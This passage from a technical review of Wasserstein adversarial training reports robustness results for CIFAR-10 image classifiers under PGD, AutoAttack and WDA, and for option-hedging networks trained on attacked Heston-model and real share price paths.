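A moderate $\lambda$ keeps both harmful perturbations in the training data, while a large one wastes weight on the harmless one. In the experiments, increasing $\lambda$ generally improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it.

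The simplest version learns a mean and spread for each colour value, draws the change to that value from the corresponding normal distribution, and squashes the change to fit within the limit. Other, faster versions train a generator to produce the distribution or the perturbations directly.

The researchers counted an image as correctly classified only if the network classified it correctly under all of their white-box attacks. By this measure, the simplest version reached 50.56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.26% for PGD training, at almost the same clean accuracy. The gain also appeared under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so hidden gradients probably don't explain it. But under 100 steps of PGD, the advantage shrank from 2.3 points over the first PGD-trained network to 0.8 over one trained with early stopping and better settings.

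### Do the gains hold against stronger attacks?

Robustness gains of roughly half a point to four points have persisted under stronger per-sample attacks. The larger gains under a shared budget still need to be tested against a stronger attack, because the fine-tuning study used 20 steps of Wasserstein PGD in both training and evaluation. The evaluation was a little harder only because it attacked the whole test set jointly instead of in batches.

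WDA, the attack by Le and colleagues, lowered accuracy by up to 19.2 points more than this search did, about twice the largest gain from fine-tuning. The gains could still hold under WDA, since it would also lower the accuracy of the starting networks. They would disappear if fine-tuning had mainly made errors harder for gradient steps to find, but not if it had moved the errors farther away. Running WDA on each network before and after fine-tuning would show which had happened.

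The per-sample figures in the same study have a similar weakness. They come from 20 steps of PGD, which left the original TRADES network with 57.05% accuracy. In the comparison by Bui and colleagues, AutoAttack left a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy at 53.08%. This 3.97-point difference is larger than the 2.95 points that fine-tuning added.

### Hedging in an uncertain market

Results on fresh data avoid this difficulty because they don't require finding the worst case. He et al. trained networks to hedge options. A bank that has sold an option may owe the buyer money later, and it offsets that risk by trading the underlying share. At each date, the network sets how much of the share to hold. The main experiments used price paths from the Heston model, in which the share's volatility also varies at random, and measured the average loss in the worst outcomes.

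Their attack uses gradient steps to adjust the size and direction of the change to each price path. The size limits how far the price can move at any date, and all paths share one budget for these sizes. A budget of 0.1 raised the loss of an ordinary network from 1.93 to about 2.45, and a budget of 0.5 raised it to about 8. The smaller attack was hard to see in the data. For budgets below 0.1, the correlation between prices at different dates changed by less than 0.005.

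He and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked paths and tested them on a million new paths from the same model. With 5,000 training paths, adversarial training reduced the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86. The worst result among networks trained on different sets of 5,000 paths fell from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 training paths, the average loss was about 1.95 with or without adversarial training. The pattern was similar when they changed the market model's parameters by up to 10%.

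One would expect this if the Wasserstein ball represents uncertainty about the true distribution. A small sample can be far from the distribution it was drawn from, so it needs a large ball. When the attack could change both price and volatility, the best budget, chosen on separate validation paths, fell from 0.5 with 5,000 training paths to 0.005 with 100,000. But the ordinary networks may also have memorised their small training sets. The Heston comparison doesn't show whether a simpler remedy for overfitting would have worked as well, and adversarial training took about ten times as much computation.

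There is less evidence from real markets. For each of five large American companies, He et al. trained networks on paths simulated from earlier prices and tested them on the actual share price path starting on 9 March 2020. When the simulator's parameters were fixed, adversarial training improved the result for all five. For Microsoft, the loss fell from 4.34 to 0.56, with the starting share price scaled to 10. When the simulated paths already allowed for uncertain parameters, adversarial training improved the results for three shares and made them slightly worse for the other two. Each result comes from a single price path, and all five paths cover the same turbulent period, so the tests are not independent.
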